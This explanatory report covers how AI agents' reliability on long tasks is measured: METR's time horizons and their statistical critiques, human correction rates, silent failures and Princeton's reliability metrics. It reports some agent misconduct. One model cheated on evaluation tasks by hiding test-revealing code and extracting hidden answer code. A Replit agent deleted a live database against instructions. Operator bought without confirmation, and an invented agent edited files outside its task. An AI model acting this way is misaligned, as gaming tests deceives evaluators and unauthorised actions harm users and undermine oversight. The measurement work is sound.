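# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on long tasks: success rates, human corrections and oversight

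## Delegating long tasks to AI agents, and what there is to measure

An AI agent consists of an AI model, usually a language model, and the software that lets it use tools in a loop to carry out a task. The tools let it read and edit files, run programs, search the web or send messages. During 2026 it became common to give agents work that would take a person hours, mostly in software. In May, more than 70% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gave it a task that would take a person over an hour, according to OpenAI's *how agents are transforming work*. People who delegate that much rarely watch all of the work or check all of it afterwards. How far to rely on the result then depends on measurements of both the agent and the people who check its work.

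### One task, from instruction to accepted result

Suppose a developer at a small firm has to move its billing code from one payment provider to another. (The example is invented, but real tasks have these features.) A skilled programmer new to the code would need about three working days. The developer instead writes a page of instructions telling a coding agent what to change, which customer records to leave alone, and that the job is finished when the existing tests pass.

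The agent starts by reading the code and proposing a plan. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists a planning mode and checkpoints among the features of Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. Its list for Codex includes review panes and a sandbox, a closed-off space where the agent can work without affecting anything else. The developer could reject the plan at this point and lose almost no work, since no code has changed yet, but in this case approves it.

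The agent now works in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as opening a file, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. Before some actions, the software shows a permission prompt, a request for a person to approve the action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that Claude Code's default settings require approval for every action, though users can switch to automatic approval. The developer has turned on automatic approval for edits and manually approves only one action, a connection to the new provider's test server.

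Half an hour in, the agent stops to ask whether refunds on old orders should go through the old provider or the new one, and the developer answers. Offering the user a choice between approaches was the most common reason Claude Code stopped on its own in an analysis by Anthropic, accounting for 35% of those stops. Later the developer notices that the agent is rewriting the invoice templates, which were not part of the job, and interrupts it. The agent resumes, finishes, and reports that all tests pass. The developer reads through the changes, sends one file back for another attempt, fixes a wrong setting by hand and accepts the result into the firm's code.

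That whole attempt is one run, and it contained five turns. A turn lasts from when an agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The five turns make up a session, which is a series of turns between one user and one agent on connected work. A correction is a human act that stops, redirects, rejects or repairs an agent's work. The developer made three corrections by interrupting the agent, returning the file and fixing the setting by hand. Approving the plan, approving the prompt and answering the question also took the developer's attention, but they weren't corrections. The correction rate is therefore 3 per task, or 0.6 per turn, and is hard to interpret without its unit. Not every correction points to an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 7% came from users who had received enough help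 to carry on alone.

Six weeks later the firm's bookkeeper finds that the new code ignores refunds when it adds up a customer's balance. No test covered refunds, so every test passed. This is a silent failure, meaning a run that looks successful but leaves the work wrong. A failed test would have given the developer a clear reason to look again before accepting the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) planted almost exactly the same defect in a short programming exercise. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose it, but a tester who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero.

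### Task length and running time

Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so the billing job has a task length of three days, though the agent may have run for only two or three hours. A headline about an agent that "worked for eight hours" may be referring to either task length or running time.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures task length mostly by paying skilled professionals to do the tasks and averaging the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon, the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, is therefore a measure of difficulty. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

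Anthropic compared the two kinds of figure. METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model of late 2025, would succeed half the time at tasks of nearly five hours. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand ran past roughly 42 minutes. These figures are compatible because METR's estimate measures how hard a task the model can do when left alone, while turn length measures how long real users' agents ran before something stopped them. Using a faster model or splitting the work among several agents also shortens running time without making the task any easier. The same caution applies to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every workday of human labour. That figure is a total of machine hours and doesn't show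 how many human hours the agents saved.

Task length is an imperfect measure, partly because it depends on who is timed. METR's professionals come to each task with about as much context as a new hire, so a person who already knows the project would often be quicker. The developer who wrote the old billing code, for example, might need one day where a newcomer needs three. A long task also has to be a connected piece of work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task, because they could be split among a thousand people. Outside such tests, usually no one has timed a person doing the work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours, but a model estimated those hours, and the sample covered only individual users who had let OpenAI train on their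 queries.

By December 2026 the best models can finish tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents inside OpenAI complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own. Models do less well on work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

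### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Evaluators usually measure an agent's capability, or what it can do, by its average success rate on a set of tasks. Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably the agent performs, and how little harm its failures cause. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that two agents can have the same success rate even if one fails on the same tasks every time and the other fails at random.

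Two agents with the same success rate can need different amounts of checking. Agents A and B might each attempt the same hundred jobs and score 90%. A fails on the ten jobs that involve time zones, while B's ten failures follow no pattern that anyone can find. A firm that knows A's weakness can give the time-zone jobs to a person and check the other ninety lightly. With B, the firm has to check all hundred jobs to find the ten failures.

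B has one advantage when its failures are visible, because the firm can rerun the failed jobs. If each attempt is independent of the last, only about one of the hundred jobs will still be wrong after a second try. Rerunning doesn't help agent A, which fails on time zones every time. When failures are silent, B loses this advantage because nobody knows which jobs to rerun.

An agent is trustworthy, by contrast, when evidence justifies relying on it for given work at given stakes. Agent A is the safer choice only for a firm that knows about the time-zone problem. A firm that has seen only the 90% figure cannot tell which agent it has. It may reasonably use either one to draft internal scripts, but should hesitate to let either run the payroll unchecked.

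Real agents fall somewhere between A and B. In an example from METR, an agent built on GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even the consistent failures help a user only if someone can predict which tasks the agent will fail.

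### Three kinds of evidence

Most evidence about AI agents on long tasks comes from tests on fixed tasks, records of real use, or experiments in which researchers plant errors to see who notices.

In a test on fixed tasks, an evaluator gives the agent problems with a set scoring method and counts the successes. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and runs each one six times independently. Using the same tasks allows a fair comparison between models, and repeating them shows whether an agent succeeds every time or only sometimes. No user intervenes, and the agent's mistakes have no real consequences. However, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR designs them to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check, and has found that agents do worse on messier work. The billing job could be included in such a test only after someone had settled the question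 about old refunds and written the answer into the instructions.

Logs of real use record people doing their own work, with their own half-stated requirements, and show where users step in. In OpenAI's record of its researchers, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. But logs don't include a correct answer to check each result against. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge whether a task had succeeded, and left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain. A failure that nobody notices can easily be recorded as a success, as the billing job would have been for six weeks. Users also choose what to delegate, so a success rate can rise because they have learned which jobs to keep for themselves. Logs can miss some human checking too. Anthropic notes that an agent that appears to work alone may have a human reviewer later in the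 process.

Logs don't show which of an agent's outputs are wrong, but researchers who plant errors can count how many of those errors people catch. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people short Python tasks and a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the supplied checks. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects that passed the checks. In 34 of the 43 cases they left unfixed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. *EduPanel* (2026) reports a similar test, in which experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. The false alarms matter too, because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every error.

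The weakness of these experiments is that the researcher decides how many errors there are and what they look like. The experiments therefore cannot show how often agents go wrong in practice, and the detection rate (the share of errors that a checker notices) depends heavily on which errors the researcher chooses. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the silent defects, depending on the task. The stakes were also low, and one participant admitted to checking less for that reason.

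People who rely on an agent mostly want to know how much of the work they accept is wrong. None of these methods measures that directly, so a rough estimate has to combine them. For example, if an agent gets ten jobs in a hundred wrong and a reviewer catches and repairs four of those, six wrong jobs are accepted. The first figure might come from a fixed test and the second from an experiment with planted errors. The estimate is then only as good as the assumption that the work and reviewers in those studies resemble the user's own.

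### Four views of what makes an agent trustworthy

People disagree about which evidence matters most when deciding what to delegate. Some think more capable models can be trusted with longer work, so rising scores on long tasks, especially METR's time horizon, are the best guide. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as a separate property that evaluators have to measure on its own, because it can stay flat while capability improves. Others look to an agent's record in use, and think it deserves more freedom as its users see it do well and find that they need to correct it less. Anthropic's study provides much of the evidence for this view, and argues that tests before release cannot fully capture how an agent will behave in deployment.

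The fourth view is that human checkers may be unreliable. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing its output alone. If so, a clean record may show only that nobody noticed the mistakes, and human graders may miss errors in tests for the same reason. The four views differ on which evidence, if any, is good enough to justify relying on work that no one will check in full.

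## The view that more capable models can be trusted with longer work

An agent moving a firm's billing code to a new payment provider has to find and change every reference to the old one, and still remember at the end what it decided at the start. A longer job leaves more room for misreadings, and one early misreading can spoil everything built on it. The case for trusting more capable models with longer work is that they make fewer mistakes and repair more of the ones they make, so people should be able to hand over longer jobs as models improve.

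### Why fewer mistakes should mean longer jobs

Suppose task length is measured in the hours a skilled person would need, and an agent makes an average of one fatal mistake every ten hours, with the same risk in every hour. The agent then has about a 90% chance of finishing a one-hour task, 45% for an eight-hour task and 2% for a forty-hour task. If a new model makes fatal mistakes half as often, those chances rise to 95%, 67% and 14%. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time doubles, from about seven hours to fourteen.

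Repairing mistakes has the same effect on success as avoiding them. An agent that makes one mistake an hour but repairs nine out of ten is left with one fatal mistake every ten hours, the same as an agent that makes one mistake every ten hours and repairs none. If the next model repairs 19 out of 20, it can finish jobs twice as long with the same success rate. Someone who only gives it one-hour tasks will see success rise from 90% to 95% and may hardly notice the improvement.

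METR's data support part of this account. In March 2026 METR's Alexander Barry fitted the results with a survival curve, which statisticians use to model deaths, treating failure as death. It predicted agents' results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual curve. But if failures were mostly bad luck, repeated runs of the same task would often end differently. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculated that if each run were independent, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same outcome about 60% of the time. In the data they did 83% of the time. Many failures therefore probably come from something in the particular task that the agent can't do. This is compatible with the capability argument, since better models can do more of those things, but it means that the arithmetic of slips per hour is too simple.

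*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) takes the argument further than most. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best model's 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra didn't take that figure literally and gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Outside METR's tests, agents had written a web browser and a C compiler from very exact specifications, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra raised the end-of-year forecast to more than 100 hours.

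Beyond that length, Cotra suggests, the idea of a time horizon may start to break down. Several people can't usefully share the debugging of one failed test, because each step depends on the one before. But a team can write a design document for a month-long software project and divide the work into pieces of a week or two. If nearly all very long projects can be divided like this, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could keep making progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months. It could still work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

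All of this is a forecast of what agents will be able to do, not a claim that people should rely on them. Others have drawn larger conclusions from the same data. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often implying that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

Thomas Kwa, who helped create METR's time-horizon measure, wrote in January 2026 that a horizon of a given number of hours doesn't mean people can delegate every task shorter than that. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because reliability is critical and errors are hard to check for. Kwa also warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix.

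### How METR arrives at a time horizon

The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks: 66 short ones, 157 from a collection of mostly software tasks called HCAST, and five from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. They take people anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours. A program marks each result as a pass or a fail.

The professionals METR times on these tasks generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, and a fourth gives up. METR leaves out the failed attempt and calculates the geometric mean of the other three times by multiplying them and taking the cube root. The result is two hours, compared with an ordinary average of two hours and twenty minutes, because the geometric mean gives one very slow person less influence. When METR has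 no usable timings for a task, it uses an estimate.

Next the agent attempts the tasks. METR first tries the model on a small separate set, to choose suitable software to run it in and fix any technical faults. Each of the six runs on a task in the main set then has a limit on time and on how much text the model can process. (Barry counted eight runs for most tasks in the data he analysed.)

METR checks runs for cheating before it counts the passes. Language models, keyword searches and METR's staff flag suspicious runs, which several people then review and rescore where necessary. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted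 hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR reported that the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs.

Finally METR fits a curve. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped line, the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply the chance falls. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. The curve depends on ratios of task length, so going from one hour to two counts the same as going from ten hours to twenty. METR also gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

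An invented example shows what the fit does. An agent attempts each of four tasks six times. The last column shows the same agent's results with one more failure, on the easiest task.

| Task length | Passes out of 6 | Passes with one extra failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 6 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 6 | 6 |
| 4 hours | 5 | 5 |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 |
| **Fitted 50% horizon** | **10.6 hours** | **12.7 hours** |

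With the original results, the curve crosses 50% at 10.6 hours, although no task is that long. Adding the extra failure raises the agent's horizon by two hours, even though the agent has done worse. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can fit a failure on an easy task only by becoming flatter everywhere, and a flatter curve reaches 50% later. Having only four tasks exaggerates the effect, but Barry also found it in METR's real data. When he changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a pass, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

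METR also calculates how uncertain each horizon is. It randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs many times, fits the curve again to each new sample, and uses the range that contains 95% of the resulting horizons as the confidence interval.

### From minutes to a working week

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Extending that trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030.

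By the end of 2025, METR's suite had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite in January 2026 from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. This made the newest estimates less uncertain: for Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. When METR recalculated the trend, the time horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

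The improvement in precision didn't last. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A test can't measure the limit of a model's ability if the model passes nearly every task.

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original, and some that call for judgement. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days. At that rate horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old seven-month rate. The new doubling time falls between METR's January figures for models since 2023 and since 2024, so the November result looks more like a continuation of the recent fast trend than a new acceleration.

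The table gives 50% horizons for some well-known models. The first five are METR's estimates from January 2026, before a March correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 is from Cotra, and the last figure is from the technology publication The Information, as cited by Faisal.

| Model | Published | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | January 2026 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
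| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | January 2026 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | January 2026 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | January 2026 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | January 2026 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Not reported |

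A working week is about 40 hours, so GPT-6 Astra has already passed the 24 hours that Cotra forecast in January for the end of the year, but not the 100 hours forecast in March. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, the best models would reach METR's working month during 2027 instead of 2030.

### How far off a single horizon can be

The intervals in the table are wide, and Kwa insists that readers take them seriously. When METR estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes in 2025, Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Critics have found several reasons for the uncertainty, and much of the criticism comes from METR's own staff.

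Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters most. The tasks, about 230 in all, range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, so a few of them can move the result for a strong model. When Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 tasks that METR has made public, it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five RE-Bench problems, including one that Opus 4.6 passed on every run after Opus 4.5 had failed every run. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply very good at this type of problem.

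Another example is GPT-5, whose estimate rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, when METR changed task suites in January, although the model was the same. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. It also notes that most of the new estimates fall within the old intervals. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't help someone who had planned work around the earlier estimate.

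Adding more long tasks is the obvious remedy, but timing people on them is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new 32-hour tasks. Having two people complete each one would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of writing the tasks.

METR has mostly relied on estimates of how long tasks take people, instead of timing them. In January it had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks, and Faisal reports that the human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates. METR still fits its curve as if every task length were exact. Barry checked the accuracy of these lengths by comparing different people's times on the same task, and by comparing estimates with timings where METR had both. About 80% of individual timings were within a factor of three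 of the task's "true" length, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task that METR lists as eight hours might actually take three hours or twenty.

Errors in the task-length estimates probably make the best models' horizons too high. Tasks rank among the longest partly because someone overestimated them, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR's figures suggest. Barry's rough correction reduces the horizons by about 30%, but he couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. When he capped all task lengths at eight hours, recent horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, which suggests that the high figures aren't due to a few greatly overestimated tasks.

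Leaving out people's failed attempts has the opposite effect and lowers the measured horizons. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes that person more than six hours, but METR's average ignores the attempt. Kwa says METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, counted the failed attempts and found that horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The same analysis found that every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down, if the people METR timed had been consistently slower or faster by the usual spread between individuals.

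Until March 2026, METR's calculation also produced flatter curves than the data justified. It included regularisation, a penalty that statisticians often add to stop a model from fitting noise, which in this case penalised steep curves. For strong models, a flatter curve means a longer horizon, as in the invented example above. METR removed the penalty on March 3, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier language models less.

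Barry then looked for other equally reasonable curves. The resulting 50% horizons differed most for Opus 4.6, by a factor of about 1.5. Most of the alternatives gave lower horizons than METR's, by up to 35% for recent models, though reasonable ones generally stayed within METR's published intervals. One alternative, which gives every model's curve the same steepness so that only the horizon differs, predicted unseen results better than METR's method.

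Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, started their October 2026 reanalysis from that version. They asked whether human time is a good measure of how hard a task is for an AI model. METR's curve assumes that difficulty rises by the same amount each time task length doubles, but Nguyen and Fithian allowed the increase to vary with task length. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each student from the same set of answers. They treated 228 tasks as the questions and 26 AI models as the students, and found that METR's assumption holds roughly for most lengths but fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty for a model hardly rises with length.

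Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart. The correction mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their horizons moved outside METR's original intervals, while the old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. For current models, the more serious implication concerns tasks that METR has only begun to add. Difficulty may not keep rising steadily with length beyond 30 hours. If it levels off again over some range of lengths, models could progress through that range quickly, and their horizons would rise sharply without much change in what they can do.

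A more basic objection is that test scores can rank models but can't show how much better one is than another. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues that a small increase in score can mean a very large increase in real capability, or the opposite. METR tries to solve this problem by using human hours, a unit that everyone understands. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that it succeeds only partly. They calculated an ability score for each model that can be plotted without conversion to human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of general ability at software tasks even where its hours aren't accurate.

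### Why the trend is firmer than the figures

Many of these errors affect all models in about the same way. If METR's professionals had all taken twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, including those that changed individual horizons by much more. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. Their method, like METR's, doesn't use release dates to estimate horizons, so it can't have built the trend into the results.

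The long record also makes the estimated doubling time less sensitive to an error in any one horizon. There are almost 14 doublings between a horizon of three seconds and one of 12 hours, so if the 12 hours should really be six, the doubling time changes by only about 8%. Kwa therefore regards the long-run slope as the paper's most important result and thinks the exact horizon of any one model matters much less.

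The evidence for the recent, faster trend is weaker. Kwa credits a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that most of the long tasks have no human timings, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025. For example, suppose the best horizon rises from one hour to 32 hours in 18 months, which is five doublings, or one every 3.6 months. If METR has overestimated its longest tasks by a factor of two, the true horizon at the end is 16 hours, and the doubling time is 4.5 months. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and progress look too slow, and has asked METR for the data to test this.

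The choice of tasks can also change the estimated trend. When METR changed suites in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell by about a fifth, from 165 days to 131, even though the two suites shared most of their tasks and the two sets of models largely overlapped. Both figures describe rapid growth, but projecting them several years ahead gives very different results. Even with a fixed set of tasks, past results are consistent with very different forecasts. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable models of progress to METR's January data. All four fit equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

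The trend is mainly a reason to keep testing. With horizons doubling about every four months, a firm that tried an agent on its longest jobs last winter and gave up has good reason to try again with a current model. A single horizon is much less useful for deciding whether to delegate a particular job. The billing work would take a skilled person three days, or about 24 hours. The interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so a firm using that model in March couldn't have told from METR's figures whether the job was well within the model's horizon or several times too long.

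## The view that reliability is separate from capability and must be measured separately

Even an exact time horizon would be an average over many tasks and runs. A firm might know that its agent has a 90% chance of completing jobs as long as the billing work, but not whether a second attempt would end the same way, whether different wording would have changed the result, or how much damage a failed attempt would do. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University argue that evaluators have to measure these things directly, because they don't automatically improve when the success rate does.

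The group's examples are agents that failed in use after their makers had judged them capable. An assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. The paper matches each failure to metrics that could have warned of it. For instance, testers could have reworded the instruction about the database to see whether the agent still obeyed it. The matches are plausible, but the group made them knowing what had gone wrong and didn't test the three systems.

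### Four concerns from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues compared reliability practices in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other industries where failures can kill people. They found the same four concerns in each and derived twelve metrics from them. Every metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | What it covers | Practice in other industries | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
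| Consistency | Whether repeated runs turn out alike | Flight-critical software must behave deterministically | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Aviation sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures and turbulence | Tool faults, changes in the environment, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail | Nuclear regulators model thousands of possible reactor failures | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
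| Safety | How much harm failures do | The worst failures must also be the rarest | Compliance, harm severity |

Engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The Princeton group doesn't think this definition fits AI agents yet. It isn't clear what counts as a failure, because an agent can reach the right result unsafely. The conditions can't be fully stated either, because nobody can list in advance all the web pages, tools and instructions an agent will encounter. The group offers its metrics as a provisional substitute. Its scores aren't probabilities, so a reliability score of 0.87 doesn't mean that the agent fails 13% of the time.

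The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. It used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. It also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of these 50 tasks, so the group kept the remaining 26. According to the paper, each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. The group then tested the agents with reworded instructions, simulated tool failures and altered data formats.

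### Whether repeated runs end the same way

To measure outcome consistency, an evaluator runs a task several times and calculates p, the share of runs that succeed. The task's score is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks.

| Share of runs that succeed (p) | Calculation | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8² | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0² | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.8)² | 0.64 |
| 0 | (−1)² | 1 |

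This formula gives an agent that fails nine times in ten the same consistency score as one that succeeds nine times in ten, and it gives a perfect score to an agent that always fails. This is deliberate, because the group wants to measure consistency separately from capability. The metric distinguishes between the two agents from the first section, which both succeed on 90% of jobs. Agent A, which fails every job involving time zones and no others, scores 1. Agent B, if it has a 90% chance of success on every job, scores about 0.64 over many runs.

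Five runs give only a rough estimate of p. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every run would score 0.2 on average, not 0, because four or all five of its results would sometimes agree by luck.

The first version of the paper also had an error in its formula for outcome consistency, which gave a task a score of 0 unless all its runs had the same outcome. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the error, which four readers noticed. *New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on that first version, put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but those figures were the share of tasks on which every run had the same outcome. The dashboard uses the corrected formula and includes some newer models, and its scores range from 0.55 to 0.87.

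Two other metrics compare the mix and order of an agent's actions across runs, and Princeton University's *Methodology* specifies that they cover only successful runs. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and runs the tests, but on another run it starts with the tests, then reads and edits. The two runs score 1 for mix because they contain the same actions, but only a third for order, because turning one sequence of three actions into the other takes two changes. On the dashboard, agents score 0.77 to 0.90 for mix and 0.58 to 0.78 for order. Rabanser and colleagues take the gap as a sign of unstable planning, but some of it comes from the metrics themselves, since runs with the same order always have the same mix. Varying the order makes an agent harder to audit but may be harmless in other work, and the group lets users leave these metrics out.

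The last consistency metric covers resources such as cost and running time. In the paper's example, an agent makes three tool calls for one request and 47 for an identical one. The score is e^(−v), where v is the typical spread of these quantities as a share of their average. A spread of half the average gives a score of 0.61.

### Succeeding eight times out of eight

People who delegate work usually want consistent success. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures this with pass^k, which it defines as the probability that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, averaged over tasks. The older pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. It suits work where a program can pick out the correct attempt, but a customer-service agent gets only one chance with each customer.

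If an agent succeeds on c of n runs of a task, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs of runs are both successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 54%.

Yao and colleagues had one language model play a customer while the agent looked up orders and made changes. A program then compared the shop's database with the one correct result. GPT-4o, OpenAI's best model at the time, succeeded on 61% of single runs in the retail tasks, but its pass^8 was just under 25%.

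This fall is also evidence of consistent behaviour, though people often cite it as proof of erratic behaviour. If every run had an independent 61% chance of success, the agent would have succeeded eight times in a row on only about 2% of tasks (0.61⁸). The real figure was twelve times higher, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. For example, an agent that always succeeded on a quarter of the tasks and had a 48% chance on each of the others would average 61% and have a pass^8 of about 25%.

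The researchers also let the simulated customer's wording vary between runs, while setting the agent to choose its most probable response each time. Some of the fall therefore reflects sensitivity to wording, which Rabanser and colleagues would count under robustness. Passing all eight runs doesn't guarantee good conduct, because an agent could process a return without asking the customer to confirm it and still leave the database in the correct state.

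### Less change in consistency than in success

Consistency and consistent success can look very different, as the dashboard's recent τ-bench figures show. The table compares three agents, using Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Agent | Released | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Overall reliability |
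|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.761 | 0.329 | 0.411 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 0.728 | 0.567 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 0.890 | 0.720 | 0.89 |

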